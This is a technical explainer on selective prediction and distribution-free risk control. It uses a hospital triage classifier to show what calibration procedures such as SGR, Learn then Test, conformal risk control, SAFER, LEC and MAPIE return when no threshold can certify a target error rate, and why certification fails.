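# What a prediction system should do when its risk guarantee cannot be met: abstaining and telling users

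## The guarantee, the threshold and what failure means

In selective prediction, a machine learning model answers some cases and withholds an answer on others. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) dates the idea back about 60 years. Many selective systems come with a statistical guarantee about the answers they give, for example that at most 5% of them are wrong. To obtain the guarantee, the operator runs the model on test cases with known answers and chooses a confidence threshold below which the system gives no answer. Sometimes no threshold supports the guarantee, and the operator must then decide what, if anything, to show the people who rely on the system.

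### A triage classifier and its parts

A hospital emergency department might use a classifier to help triage arriving patients. The classifier uses each patient's intake record (age, symptoms, pulse, blood pressure) to output a label, "urgent" or "can wait", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The hospital sets a threshold, say 0.90. If the score is at least 0.90, the label goes on the patient's file. Otherwise the system abstains, which means it withholds its prediction for that one case, and a triage nurse assesses the patient without it. The fallback is whatever handles the case instead, such as a nurse, a stronger model, or a safe default like treating the patient as urgent. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* gives the same rule for clinical use in terms of uncertainty instead of confidence. The model predicts when its uncertainty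 is low enough and otherwise defers to a clinician.

A score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six language models on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text. Their average reported confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their actual risk ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the dataset. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method only requires the score to rank cases so that the model is right more often on the higher-scoring ones. The hospital then uses data to find the error rate at a given threshold.

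Loss is a number for how bad a single output was, and risk is the average loss on new cases. More serious mistakes can be given a higher loss. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a brain-scan classifier where the loss is 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for the mildest mistake. For the triage classifier, the loss will be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk an error rate. However, this gives the same loss to sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room as to sending one with a sprained ankle to the front of the queue.

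Suppose the classifier would get 120 of 1,000 patients wrong if it labelled all of them, so its base risk (written μ) is 12%. With the threshold at 0.90, it labels 700 patients and gets 28 of those wrong. Its answer rate is 70%, and its selective risk, the risk among answered cases only, is 4%. Papers on selective prediction call the answer rate "coverage", which has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

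Raising the threshold usually lowers the selective risk, and it either reduces the number of answers or leaves it unchanged. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was about 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. Their system answered 96% of the test images for a target of 5% error and just under 79% for a target of 1%. But raising the threshold can also increase the selective risk. If the hospital moves its threshold from 0.90 to 0.92 and the 150 patients who no longer get an answer all had correct labels, 28 errors remain among 550 answers, and the selective risk rises from 4% to 5.1%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats selective classification as a separate case for this reason.

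### The promise in one formula

The hospital begins by declaring the highest risk it will accept. This is the target risk, α, here 5%. It then collects calibration data: patients whose records the developer did not use in training and whose true urgency a physician has since established. These patients are a sample, and a lucky sample can make a poor threshold look good, so the hospital also states how often it is prepared to be fooled in this way. That is the failure probability, δ, here 10%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, have the user choose both numbers in advance and offer 10% as a representative δ. In the form that Kotte uses, the guarantee is

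$$\Pr_D\{\text{a certified threshold } \hat\lambda \text{ exists and } R(\hat\lambda) > \alpha\} \le \delta$$

where D is the calibration data, λ̂ the threshold that the procedure certifies on those data, and R(λ̂) the true selective risk at that threshold. A certified threshold is one for which the calibration data establish the guarantee at the chosen α and δ.

The probability is over the random draw of calibration patients. Suppose 100 hospitals serve the same population and each calibrates the same classifier on its own sample. On average, no more than 10 of them will certify a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%. The formula counts only certified thresholds, so a hospital that certifies none cannot be one of the 10. The formula does not limit how far above 5% the error rates at those hospitals can be. It also covers only the overall error rate among answered patients, which could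 be 4% even if the rate among the very old is 15%.

All this depends on the calibration patients resembling future patients. The usual minimal assumption is exchangeability, which means that calibration cases and new cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. High-probability guarantees like the one above generally make the stronger assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). Calibrating in January and deploying through a summer heatwave would break either assumption. Defining a case carelessly can also break them. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* evaluates its guarantee patient by patient, because treating several coughs from one person as independent cases can yield misleading results. A triage dataset in which the same patients return every month has the same problem. Bates and colleagues point out that the model may have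 been trained on a quite different population, provided that the calibration data match the cases on which the hospital will use it.

### A guarantee that holds only on average

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar-sounding guarantee that has no δ. It guarantees that the expected loss on a new case, averaged over both the new case and the calibration data, is at most α. Suppose half of all possible calibration samples lead to a threshold with 2% error and the other half to one with 8%, at equal answer rates. The average error is 5%, so the guarantee holds for α = 5%. But a hospital with the second threshold has an 8% error rate for as long as it keeps that threshold, and its own calibration data may not show this. The same procedure would violate the high-probability guarantee with δ = 10%, because half of the calibration samples lead to an error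 above α.

The paper's own experiments show this spread. On images of gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels, the mean risk over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Because the mean was so near the target, many individual splits must have exceeded 10%, though part of the scatter comes from the limited number of test images (781) rather than from the calibration. Conformal prediction has a similar spread. It outputs a set of possible labels and guarantees that the set contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the coverage. With 1,000 calibration points, the coverage a user actually gets is typically between 88% and 92%, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021). *Conformal Prediction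 via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains more generally that the average guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution of coverage, while the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration sample turns up.

Average guarantees are popular because they assume only exchangeability and can require little calibration data. For losses that never increase as the output becomes more cautious, the conformal risk control rule accepts a 5% target after 19 calibration cases with no errors. Selective risk can increase with caution, as the move from 0.90 to 0.92 showed, so the rule can't be applied to the triage classifier without changes.

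A stated δ can also refer to different things. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attach a 1 − δ confidence level to a guarantee that still averages over the final calibration sample, and they state that this does not imply a guarantee for each individual threshold. A hospital calibrates once and keeps using the resulting threshold, so it needs a guarantee that this threshold meets the risk limit with high probability over the calibration sample. From here on, "certified" refers to that kind of guarantee.

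### Forty flawless cases and forty-five

Suppose the hospital fixes the threshold at 0.90 before it looks at any calibration data, because trying many thresholds on the same data requires more evidence. The classifier answers k of the calibration cases, all correctly. How high could its true selective risk still be?

If the true risk is b, the chance that k independent answers are all correct is (1 − b)^k. The higher the risk, the less likely a clean record. The hospital therefore looks for the value of b at which the chance of a clean record has dropped to exactly δ. Setting (1 − b)^k = δ gives

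$$b = 1 - \delta^{1/k}$$

This upper confidence bound is a number, computed from the calibration data, that the true risk exceeds with probability at most δ. The hospital certifies the threshold if the bound is no higher than α.

With δ = 0.10 and 40 answers, all correct, the bound is 1 − 0.10^(1/40), or 5.6%. This is above the 5% target, so the threshold fails. With 45 answers, all correct, the bound is 4.99% and the threshold passes. The classifier is the same in both cases, but the hospital has five more answered patients in the second. Patients on whom the classifier abstains don't count, so at an answer rate of 70% the hospital needs about 65 labelled records to get 45 answers.

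When there are errors, the same reasoning applies with the full binomial formula in place of (1 − b)^k, and the requirement climbs quickly.

| Answered calibration cases | Errors | Upper bound at δ = 0.10 | Target of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 5.6% | not certified |
| 45 | 0 | 4.99% | certified |
| 45 | 1 | 8.4% | not certified |
| 77 | 1 | 4.96% | certified |

A stricter δ also requires more error-free answers. At δ = 0.05, the hospital would need 59 instead of 45. A better formula would not make 40 cases enough, since Geifman and El-Yaniv describe this exact binomial bound as the tightest possible in the setting, and Bates and colleagues say that it should always be used when the loss is 0 or 1. The simple Hoeffding bound, which many papers present first because it is easy to state, would require 461 error-free answers instead of 45 for the same 5% target.

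Medical statisticians use this calculation in small drug trials. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive it for a pilot study in which no patient suffers the side effect being studied. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. If seven patients receive a protective therapy alongside cisplatin and none loses hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the therapy is below 31%. Seven patients are too few to rule out rates much below 31%, and Carter and Woolson warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless from a small study without adverse events.

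### Not certified is not the same as unsafe

Failing the 5% target also doesn't mean that a classifier's true selective risk is above 5%. With 40 answered cases, even a classifier that makes no errors fails, because the bound cannot go below 5.6%. With 45 cases, a classifier that makes no errors passes, but a good classifier will often make some. If its true selective risk is 1%, it has about a 36% chance of making at least one error in 45 answers and failing.

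The asymmetry comes from the way the test works. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the risk at a given threshold is above α, and certify the threshold only if the data contradict that hypothesis strongly enough. Weak data don't rule out the hypothesis, but they don't support it either. To show that the classifier is unsafe, the hospital would have to start from the opposite hypothesis, that the risk is at most 5%, and find strong enough evidence against it. With 45 answered cases and the same 10% allowance for error, no mistakes would certify the threshold, five or more would be evidence that the risk is above target, and one to four would be inconclusive. Wang and colleagues write of their own certificates that "Certificate unavailability does not establish unsafety", and this applies to the whole family of methods.

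### When the whole system refuses

During use, the triage classifier abstains case by case, on perhaps 30% of patients, so that it can meet the guarantee on the other 70%. Refusal applies to the whole system and happens once, at calibration, before the first patient arrives. The system refuses when no threshold can be certified, which means there is no confidence level at which the hospital can label a file and claim the guarantee for it.

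The literature tends to use "abstain" both for declining a single input and for withholding the whole predictor. Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier abstains by returning "don't know" for a single input. *Learn then Test* uses the same verb for withholding the entire calibrated predictor when the risk cannot be controlled at the requested level. Wang and colleagues have a special symbol for "full abstention", a setting in which the system accepts no cases. *Risk Control*, in the documentation for MAPIE, a Python library that implements several of these methods, warns that a valid setting may not exist for every combination of model, dataset, target and confidence level.

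After a refusal, the hospital can withhold all predictions until it has more calibration data or a better model, pass every case to a fallback, or keep showing the labels with a warning. In an emergency department, the fallback is the nurse already on duty. A symptom checker on a website may have no fallback, in which case withholding predictions leaves the patient with nothing. Labels shown with a warning are uncertified outputs, meaning predictions that reach a user without an established guarantee at the target risk. The first two responses satisfy the formula automatically because no certified threshold exists, but the formula leaves out the nurse's mistakes and the harm of a longer wait. The formula does not cover the third response. Whether that response is ever the better choice depends on how good the fallback is and what people do when they read the warning.

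## What existing procedures return when no threshold passes

When no threshold passes, several well-known calibration procedures can still return a threshold whose bound is above the target, or a default setting that meets the guarantee by giving the user almost no information. An operator would prefer a clear refusal in either case.

### A search that returns its last attempt

Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 calibration patients, with α = 5% and δ = 10%. SGR sorts the patients by confidence score and first sets the threshold so that the classifier answers the more confident half. It counts the errors among those 500 patients and computes the exact binomial upper bound. If the bound is below the target, SGR lowers the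 threshold so that the classifier answers more patients. Otherwise it raises the threshold. With 1,000 patients the search takes ten steps, and because all ten use the same data, each step uses only a tenth of δ, or 1%.

SGR outputs the last threshold it tried and the bound at that threshold, without checking whether the bound meets the target. If every attempt fails, the search keeps raising the threshold, and the number of calibration patients answered falls from 500 to 250, 125, 63 and eventually one. At the 1% level, a 5% target requires at least 90 answers, even if none are wrong, so after the first three attempts fail, the other seven are certain to fail too. The hospital still receives a classifier, which answers only patients who score at least as high as the highest-scoring calibration patient. If the classifier labelled that calibration patient correctly, the certified bound on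 its error rate is 99%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's theorem does cover that certificate, since it limits the chance that the true risk exceeds the reported bound, whatever the bound turns out to be. In their introduction they promise a test error no larger than the target with probability at least 1 − δ, which the algorithm does not ensure. They acknowledge in a footnote that the bound can end up far from the target if the confidence scores rank cases badly. This problem doesn't appear in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where each bound came out at or just below its target (4.91% for a target of 5%, for example). On harder data, the operator has to compare the bound with the target and treat a bound above the target as a refusal.

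### An empty set of thresholds

*Learn then Test*, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, includes the comparison with the target in the procedure. The operator lists the candidate thresholds before calibration, for example every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. For each candidate, the procedure computes a p-value, here the chance of seeing so few errors if the true risk were exactly the target α. For 45 answers without an error and a 5% target, the p-value is 0.95^45, or 9.9%. A low p-value is evidence that the risk is below the target. The procedure returns every threshold whose p-value is low enough, and the operator may pick any of them, even after seeing how each one performed on the calibration data. The hospital would normally pick the threshold that lets the system answer the most patients.

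The cutoff for each test depends on the number of candidates. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for how false certificates accumulate without a correction. If 20 thresholds all had a true risk just above the target, and the hospital tested each independently at the 10% level, it would have about an 88% chance of certifying at least one. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their patients, so the real tests are correlated and the chance is lower. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of candidates. With the 1,001 candidates above, the hospital would run each test at about the 0.01% level and would need 180 answers without an error instead of 45.

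If no threshold has a low enough p-value, the procedure returns an empty set and the operator gets no predictor. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the highest risk in an empty set as minus infinity, so the guarantee still holds. A procedure that always returned an empty set would therefore also satisfy their theorem.

### Starting from the strictest threshold

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the Bonferroni correction. The operator orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually with the strictest first because it is the most likely to pass. The procedure tests each threshold in turn at the full level δ, stops at the first failure, and certifies every threshold that passed before it. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) describes the same steps for a recommender system, which starts with very short lists of recommendations and lengthens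 them until the p-value rises above δ.

The stopping rule makes the correction unnecessary. Suppose the hospital tests 0.99, 0.98 and so on downwards, and 0.93 is the first threshold in that order whose true risk is above 5%. To certify any bad threshold, the procedure must first reach 0.93 and pass it by mistake. The chance of that is at most 10%, and later tests cannot raise it. Angelopoulos and colleagues report large improvements over Bonferroni in their experiments.

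In selective classification, however, the classifier also answers the fewest cases at the strictest threshold. Suppose that at 0.99 the triage classifier answers 30 of the 1,000 calibration patients and gets all of them right. The bound is 7.4%, so the first test fails and the procedure returns an empty set. At 0.90, the classifier might answer 700 patients with 20 errors, for a bound just under 4%. That threshold would have passed, but the procedure stops before testing it.

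In their selective classification experiment on ImageNet, Angelopoulos and colleagues deal with this by dropping every threshold at which the model answers fewer than 25 calibration images. Their target error rate was 15%, which 25 answers can meet with one error. A hospital that used the same cutoff for a 5% target might start at a threshold it could not certify, since even 25 correct answers out of 25 give an error bound of 8.8%. It would do better to choose the starting point from unlabelled intake records, which show roughly how many patients score above each threshold without revealing anything about errors.

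The operator can also start the sequence at several points and divide δ among them. With 20 starting points, each test runs at the 0.5% level and needs 104 answers without an error to certify a 5% target, still fewer than the 180 that Bonferroni requires. A single bad starting point also no longer ends the search. A more general version, sequential graphical testing, gives each threshold a share of δ and transfers that share to neighbouring thresholds once the threshold passes. In all these variants, an empty set can result from the order of testing as well as from the classifier.

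### Prediction sets and the safe default

Prediction-set methods, such as conformal prediction, avoid refusal by lengthening the list of labels they output, which makes the answer vaguer. In the setting of Bates and colleagues, a parameter λ controls the list's length. Increasing λ lengthens the list and never increases the loss, and at the largest value, λ_max, the risk is zero. For the triage classifier, λ_max would put both "urgent" and "can wait" on every file, so the list would always contain the correct label but give the nurse no information.

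Bates and colleagues choose the smallest λ for which the upper confidence bound is below α at that value and at every larger one. This resembles fixed-sequence testing that starts from λ_max. With only 40 calibration patients, the exact bound is 5.6% even at λ_max, where the calibration data cannot contain errors. No λ passes, so the selection formula does not define a result. The hospital can still use λ_max for every patient and keep the guarantee, because it knows without any data that a list of both labels is never wrong.

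In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues write this default into the algorithm. It chooses the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{n \hat R_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where n is the number of calibration cases, R̂ₙ(λ) their average loss at λ, and B the largest possible loss. Adding B treats the new case as if it had the largest possible loss. If no λ satisfies the condition, the algorithm sets λ̂ to λ_max. The theorem assumes that the loss at λ_max is at most α in every case, so the default meets the target by assumption. The procedure therefore always returns a setting, whatever the data and the target.

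The condition also gives a minimum amount of data. In the best case the average calibration loss is zero, and only B/(n + 1) ≤ α remains. Rearranging gives n ≥ B/α − 1, which for losses of at most 1 becomes

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

This is why a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration cases. A 1% target needs 99, and a 0.1% target needs 999. If the loss is 0 or 1 and there is one error in the calibration data, the minimum for 5% rises to 39. A hospital with 18 calibration patients would get λ_max however well the classifier performed, and every patient's file would carry both labels.

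When the procedure returns both labels, nothing marks the output as a failure, so a nurse who sees them on a file can't tell whether the patient is a hard case or the hospital had too little calibration data. Staff will soon notice if every file carries both labels, but with 80 possible diagnoses, they could mistake a very long list for ordinary caution. Conformal risk control rarely reports failure because it assumes that a sufficiently cautious output exists.

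### Why a system that abstains has no such default

At its most cautious threshold, the triage classifier abstains on every patient. Its selective risk is then zero errors divided by zero answers, which is undefined. The hospital could instead define the loss for each patient as 1 if the classifier labels the file wrongly and 0 if it labels it correctly or abstains. Abstaining on every patient would then have zero loss, and raising the threshold could never increase the loss, so conformal risk control would apply.

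But this guarantee limits the share of all patients who receive a wrong label, while a nurse reading a labelled file needs to know the error rate among labelled files. If 50 of 1,000 patients receive wrong labels, the classifier meets a 5% limit whether it labelled 900 patients or 100, but in the second case half of its labels are wrong.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) combines abstention with prediction sets. The first stage decides which cases to accept while keeping the answer rate above a chosen level. The second stage applies conformal risk control to the accepted cases only and outputs a list of labels for each. The minimum of 1/α − 1 calibration cases (rounded up) therefore applies to the accepted cases. For a 5% target, the search skips any first-stage threshold that accepts fewer than 19 calibration cases.

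Their search algorithm also has a default, though they don't present it as a failure rule. It starts with the second-stage threshold set to infinity, which puts every label on the list, and returns that setting if it skips every candidate. The system then accepts a patient and gives the nurse both labels. This is more misleading than abstaining, because accepting a case is supposed to mean that the system can handle it.

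### When the default is a larger model

*Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) studies early-exit networks, which save computing time by taking the answer from an intermediate layer when the confidence there is above a threshold. A lower threshold lets more inputs exit early. If calibration finds no acceptable threshold, the system defaults to a threshold of 1 and runs every input through the whole network.

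The full network is a safe default only because Jazbec and colleagues define risk as how much worse the early answers are than the full network's, which gives the full network zero risk by construction. If a full triage network is wrong on 12% of patients and the hospital tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points, an early-exit version that is wrong on 17% meets the target. A second version of their risk replaces the true labels with the full network's output, which allows calibration on unlabelled data. In that version, the full network could be wrong about every patient and still have zero risk. Jazbec and colleagues note that both measures are largely independent of how accurate the network is.

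This is a reasonable choice when the operator has already decided to deploy the full network and wants to know how much speed it can gain. It does not help a hospital find out whether the full network is good enough. For the risks that Jazbec and colleagues use, the full network is always a risk-controlling predictor, so an empty set of thresholds would mean only that the calibration data were too weak to certify it. They write instead that an empty set implies that no risk-controlling predictor exists.

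### Procedures that refuse outright

Open-ended questions have no list of all possible answers, so a procedure can't fall back on returning every answer, as it can by putting both labels on a file. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, criticise earlier methods for assuming that a language model will produce an acceptable answer to every question if it tries often enough. Their procedure draws several answers to each question, up to a cap M. For each number of answers s up to M, it counts how often the first s answers to a calibration question include no acceptable one, and computes the exact binomial upper bound on that miss rate. It then uses the smallest s whose bound is at most α. If the bound is still above α at the cap, SAFER abstains.

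More attempts help only with questions that the model sometimes gets right. Suppose there are 500 calibration questions and the model finds no acceptable answer to 30 of them within the cap. The miss rate is then at least 6% for every s, so the procedure cannot certify a 5% target with any number of attempts up to the cap. The operator could raise the cap, accept a higher target or use another model.

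When the first stage succeeds, a second stage removes answers with high uncertainty scores. It applies conformal risk control with a separate target, β, to the calibration questions for which the model found an acceptable answer. If no threshold passes, this stage can safely remove nothing, so only the first stage needs a rule for refusal. Together the two stages allow a miss rate of up to α + β − αβ, or 9.75% if both targets are 5%. With those targets on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, five language models had average miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9%.

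SAFER uses "abstention" both when the whole system refuses at the cap and when the model gives no acceptable answer to a single question in M attempts. An operator who reads "the model abstained" in a log would need to know which had happened.

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, have an equally explicit rule for selective prediction. If a threshold accepts k calibration cases, of which e are wrong, it passes when

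$$e - \alpha k \le -1$$

In LEC, a threshold passes when (e + 1)/k ≤ α, where k is the number of accepted cases and e is the number of errors among them. For a 5% target, a threshold passes with 20 accepted cases and no errors, or with 40 and one error. LEC chooses the passing threshold that accepts the most cases. If none passes, it treats the target as infeasible for that model and abstains on every input.

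The same rule applies to a pair of models. The first model answers the cases on which it is confident and passes the rest to the second, and the system abstains if neither is confident. Calibration searches for a pair of thresholds that keeps the whole system's error rate within the target. If no pair passes, the system again abstains on everything. Adding a stronger model as a fallback makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

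LEC needs 20 error-free answers, compared with 45 for the exact binomial bound, because its claimed guarantee holds only on average, and there is a counterexample even to that claim. The word "infeasible" is too strong, because with fewer than 20 accepted cases every threshold fails a 5% target even if the model makes no mistakes.

### What the MAPIE library does

In the software library MAPIE, the class for binary classifiers has a `calibrate` method that looks for valid thresholds and a `predict` method that applies the best one. According to the documentation of version 1.1.0, `predict` raises a `ValueError` instead of returning a label if calibration found no valid threshold. This is close to the refusal that the theory calls for, although `predict` raises the same type of error when the programmer has forgotten to calibrate. A program that catches the error and falls back on the classifier's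 ordinary 0.5 cutoff would send uncertified outputs to users without anyone having decided to do so.

The error occurs when the program first requests predictions, which may be after deployment. An operator can detect the problem earlier by checking the list of valid settings as soon as calibration ends. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention* prints the length of this list in a simulated example, where a language model judges whether answers contain made-up information. The judge has two thresholds and abstains when its score falls between them. The example requires at least 85% precision when the judge clears an answer, at least 80% when it flags one, and abstention on no more than 20% of answers, all with 90% confidence. Three pairs of thresholds pass, and with the pair the library selects, the judge abstains on 7.7% of the test answers.

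The limit on abstention makes failure more likely, because a pair of thresholds that is accurate enough may still leave too many answers undecided. Without the limit, the judge could meet both precision targets by deciding only the easiest cases. An operator who needs a minimum answer rate should include it in the calibration in this way, since a certified system that gives answers for only 1% of patients is of little use to an emergency department.

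### Outputs on failure by procedure

| Procedure | Type of guarantee | Safe default | Output when nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk (SGR) | High probability, for the reported bound | None | The last threshold tried and its bound, which can be far above the target |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | High probability | A list of every label | Undefined by the selection formula; the operator can use the default |
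| Learn then Test, including fixed-sequence testing | High probability | None | An empty set and no predictor |
| Conformal risk control | Average | The most cautious setting, such as every label | The default, with nothing to mark it as a failure |
| Selective conformal risk control | Average or high probability, depending on the variant | Every label, for accepted cases | The default |
| Early-exit networks | Average or high probability, relative to the full network | The full network | The full network's answer |
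| SAFER | High probability for drawing answers, average for filtering them | None for drawing answers; for filtering, removing nothing | Abstention by the whole system |
| LEC | Average, with a known counterexample | None | The target treated as infeasible, and abstention on every input |
| MAPIE's class for binary classifiers | High probability | None | A `ValueError` from `predict` |

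## Why a target risk cannot be certified

An empty set of thresholds does not show why calibration failed. The model may make too many mistakes, the hospital may have too few labelled patients, or the confidence score may not separate right labels from wrong ones. The hospital may also want the classifier to give answers for more patients than it can while meeting the target risk. Even when calibration succeeds, the certificate may be void if later patients differ from the calibration patients. More calibration data helps with only some of these problems.

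### A high base risk

If the triage classifier labelled all 1,000 patients, it would get 120 wrong. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it would have to abstain on at least 74 patients, even if it abstained only on those it would have labelled wrongly. After 73 such abstentions the error rate is still just over 5%, and after 74 it is just under, with 46 errors among 926 answers.

Kotte gives the general form of this minimum. Let p be the answer rate and M the largest possible loss on a single case. The base risk μ combines the loss on answered cases with the loss the model would have had on the rest. If the selective risk is at most α, the answered cases contribute at most αp. The other cases contribute at most M(1 − p), because none of them can have a loss above M. Therefore

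$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p)$$

and solving for the abstention rate gives

$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}$$

This is the abstention floor. Kotte's paper appears to be an unreviewed preprint, but these few lines are the whole proof. The proof holds for any method of choosing which cases to answer and any amount of calibration data.

In one of Kotte's examples, a 72-billion-parameter language model extracts names from news text with a base risk of 0.24. For a target of 0.10 and M = 1, the floor is (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), so the system must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same family has a base risk of 0.42 and a floor of 35.6%. A better model lowers the floor, but more calibration data only makes the estimate of it more precise. With 1,000 labelled cases, Kotte subtracts about 4.3 percentage points to allow for sampling error, which leaves a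 floor of about 11.3% for the larger model.

A smaller M raises the minimum abstention rate, because each abstention then removes less loss. If the worst possible extraction had a loss of 0.5, the larger model would have to abstain on at least 35% of inputs (0.14/0.40).

The system must abstain at least as often as the floor, but that may not be enough. Abstaining exactly at the floor meets the target only if every withheld case has the largest possible loss. If every extraction were slightly wrong, with a loss of exactly 0.24, the answered cases would average 0.24 however many the system withheld, so no answer rate would meet a target of 0.10. Right-or-wrong labels avoid this problem because a wrong label always has the largest loss, but the system still needs a score that identifies the wrong ones.

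A threshold can also be certified when the base risk is above the target. The triage classifier has a base risk of 12%, but its selective risk at a threshold of 0.90 is 4%, and 35 of the settings that Kotte certified had a base risk above the target. Kotte's claim that computing μ "decides feasibility" is too strong. The calculation gives a minimum abstention rate, and the operator still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable.

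### Too few answered cases

As the 40 flawless cases showed, a good model can fail for lack of evidence. A 10% target at δ = 10% requires 22 error-free answers for one threshold fixed in advance, and more if the hospital searches over many. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, apparently also an unreviewed preprint, treat every calibration score as a candidate threshold. With 200 calibration cases there are 200 candidates, and the Bonferroni correction leaves each test a failure probability δ′ of 0.1/200, or 0.05%. If the model makes no errors in k answers, the exact binomial bound meets the target when

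$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

and Hoeffding's bound meets it when

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta')}{2\alpha^2}$$

| Target risk | Error-free answers needed, exact binomial bound | Error-free answers needed, Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | about 380 |
| 5% | 149 | about 1,520 |

With only 200 cases, Hoeffding's bound cannot certify either target, even for a perfect model. The exact bound certifies the 10% target if the 73 highest-scoring cases are all correct. If Hoeffding's bound gives an empty set on right-or-wrong answers, the operator should therefore recalculate with the exact bound before collecting more data or blaming the model.

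As the dataset grows, the search requires only slightly more error-free answers, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For a 10% target, it rises from 73 error-free answers with 200 candidates to 94 with 2,000 calibration cases and 2,000 candidates. A single error raises it slightly more, from 73 answers to 96 with the original 200 candidates.

A classifier is hardest to certify when its true risk is only slightly below the target. Suppose the hospital fixes the triage threshold at 0.90 in advance and calibrates on 1,000 patients. The classifier answers 700 and gets 28 wrong, which matches its true selective risk of 4%. The exact upper bound at δ = 10% is 5.1%, so the threshold cannot be certified for a 5% target. At the same error rate, it would pass with 35 errors among 875 answers, which takes 1,250 calibration patients. A classifier with an error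 rate near 2% would pass with two errors among 105 answers. The number of answers needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true risk and the target, so halving the gap takes about four times as many.

The exact binomial bound applies only when the loss is 0 or 1. If the hospital gives a missed heart attack a higher loss than a sprained ankle sent to the front of the queue, it needs a different bound. It can rescale the losses to lie between 0 and 1 and use one of the three bounds that Kotte compares. With a 5% target and δ = 10%, a fixed threshold needs a record of at least 600 answers to pass under the form of Hoeffding's bound that Kotte uses, even if none of them has any loss. It needs 141 under the empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for the observed variance, and 95 under a betting bound. The betting bound tracks an imaginary stake that grows when an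 answer's loss is below the target and shrinks when it is above. The threshold passes once the stake has grown by a factor of 1/δ, which is 10 here.

The operator can also ask for a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) avoids needing a bound that holds at every threshold simultaneously. One of its procedures controls the average loss per released case in a batch, averaged over calibration samples and batches, where a batch with no released cases counts as zero. If a system released answers in only one batch out of ten, and half of those answers were wrong, the controlled quantity would be 5%, but the patients who received answers would face a 50% error rate. Switching to such a guarantee because the stronger one failed changes what the operator promises without adding evidence that the system meets the original target.

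### A score that ranks errors badly

At the 0.90 threshold, the triage classifier abstains on 300 of 1,000 patients to reach a selective risk of 4%. It would have labelled 208 of those 300 correctly. A score that ranked every wrong label below every right one would bring the risk under 4% with only 84 abstentions. Kotte calls the extra abstention caused by imperfect ranking the ordering gap.

With a useless confidence score, this gap extends from the floor to 100% abstention. If the hospital assigned scores at random, the classifier's true selective risk would be 12% at every threshold, and the hospital could keep errors below 5% only by abstaining on everyone. The abstention floor would still be 7.4%, because it depends only on the base risk, the target and the largest loss. More calibration data would only make it clearer that every threshold fails.

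*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares real selective classifiers with an ideal one that makes no avoidable mistakes and answers cases in order of their true chance of being correct. It divides the shortfall into four parts:

- **Bayes noise** comes from inputs that do not determine the answer, such as an intake record that fits both indigestion and a heart attack.
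- **Approximation limits** are mistakes on cases that a better model would get right.
- **Ranking error** mixes confident mistakes with hesitant correct answers.
- **Statistical noise** comes from limited samples.

The paper recommends cleaner labels, stronger models and better ranking. To see whether label quality is part of the problem, the hospital could ask two physicians to judge the same patients independently and check how often they disagree.

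Adjusting the scores so that 0.90 means a 90% chance of being right usually does not improve the ranking. If the adjustment keeps patients in the same order, the available cutoffs still select the same groups of patients, with the same errors. A different kind of score can help. Kotte found that agreement among ten sampled answers was the best general-purpose score on seven of eight datasets, often well ahead of scores based on the model's word probabilities. Combining several scores brought little more improvement and did not certify any setting that a single score had failed to certify. The guarantee also requires fitting any combination on data outside the calibration set.

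### A required minimum answer rate

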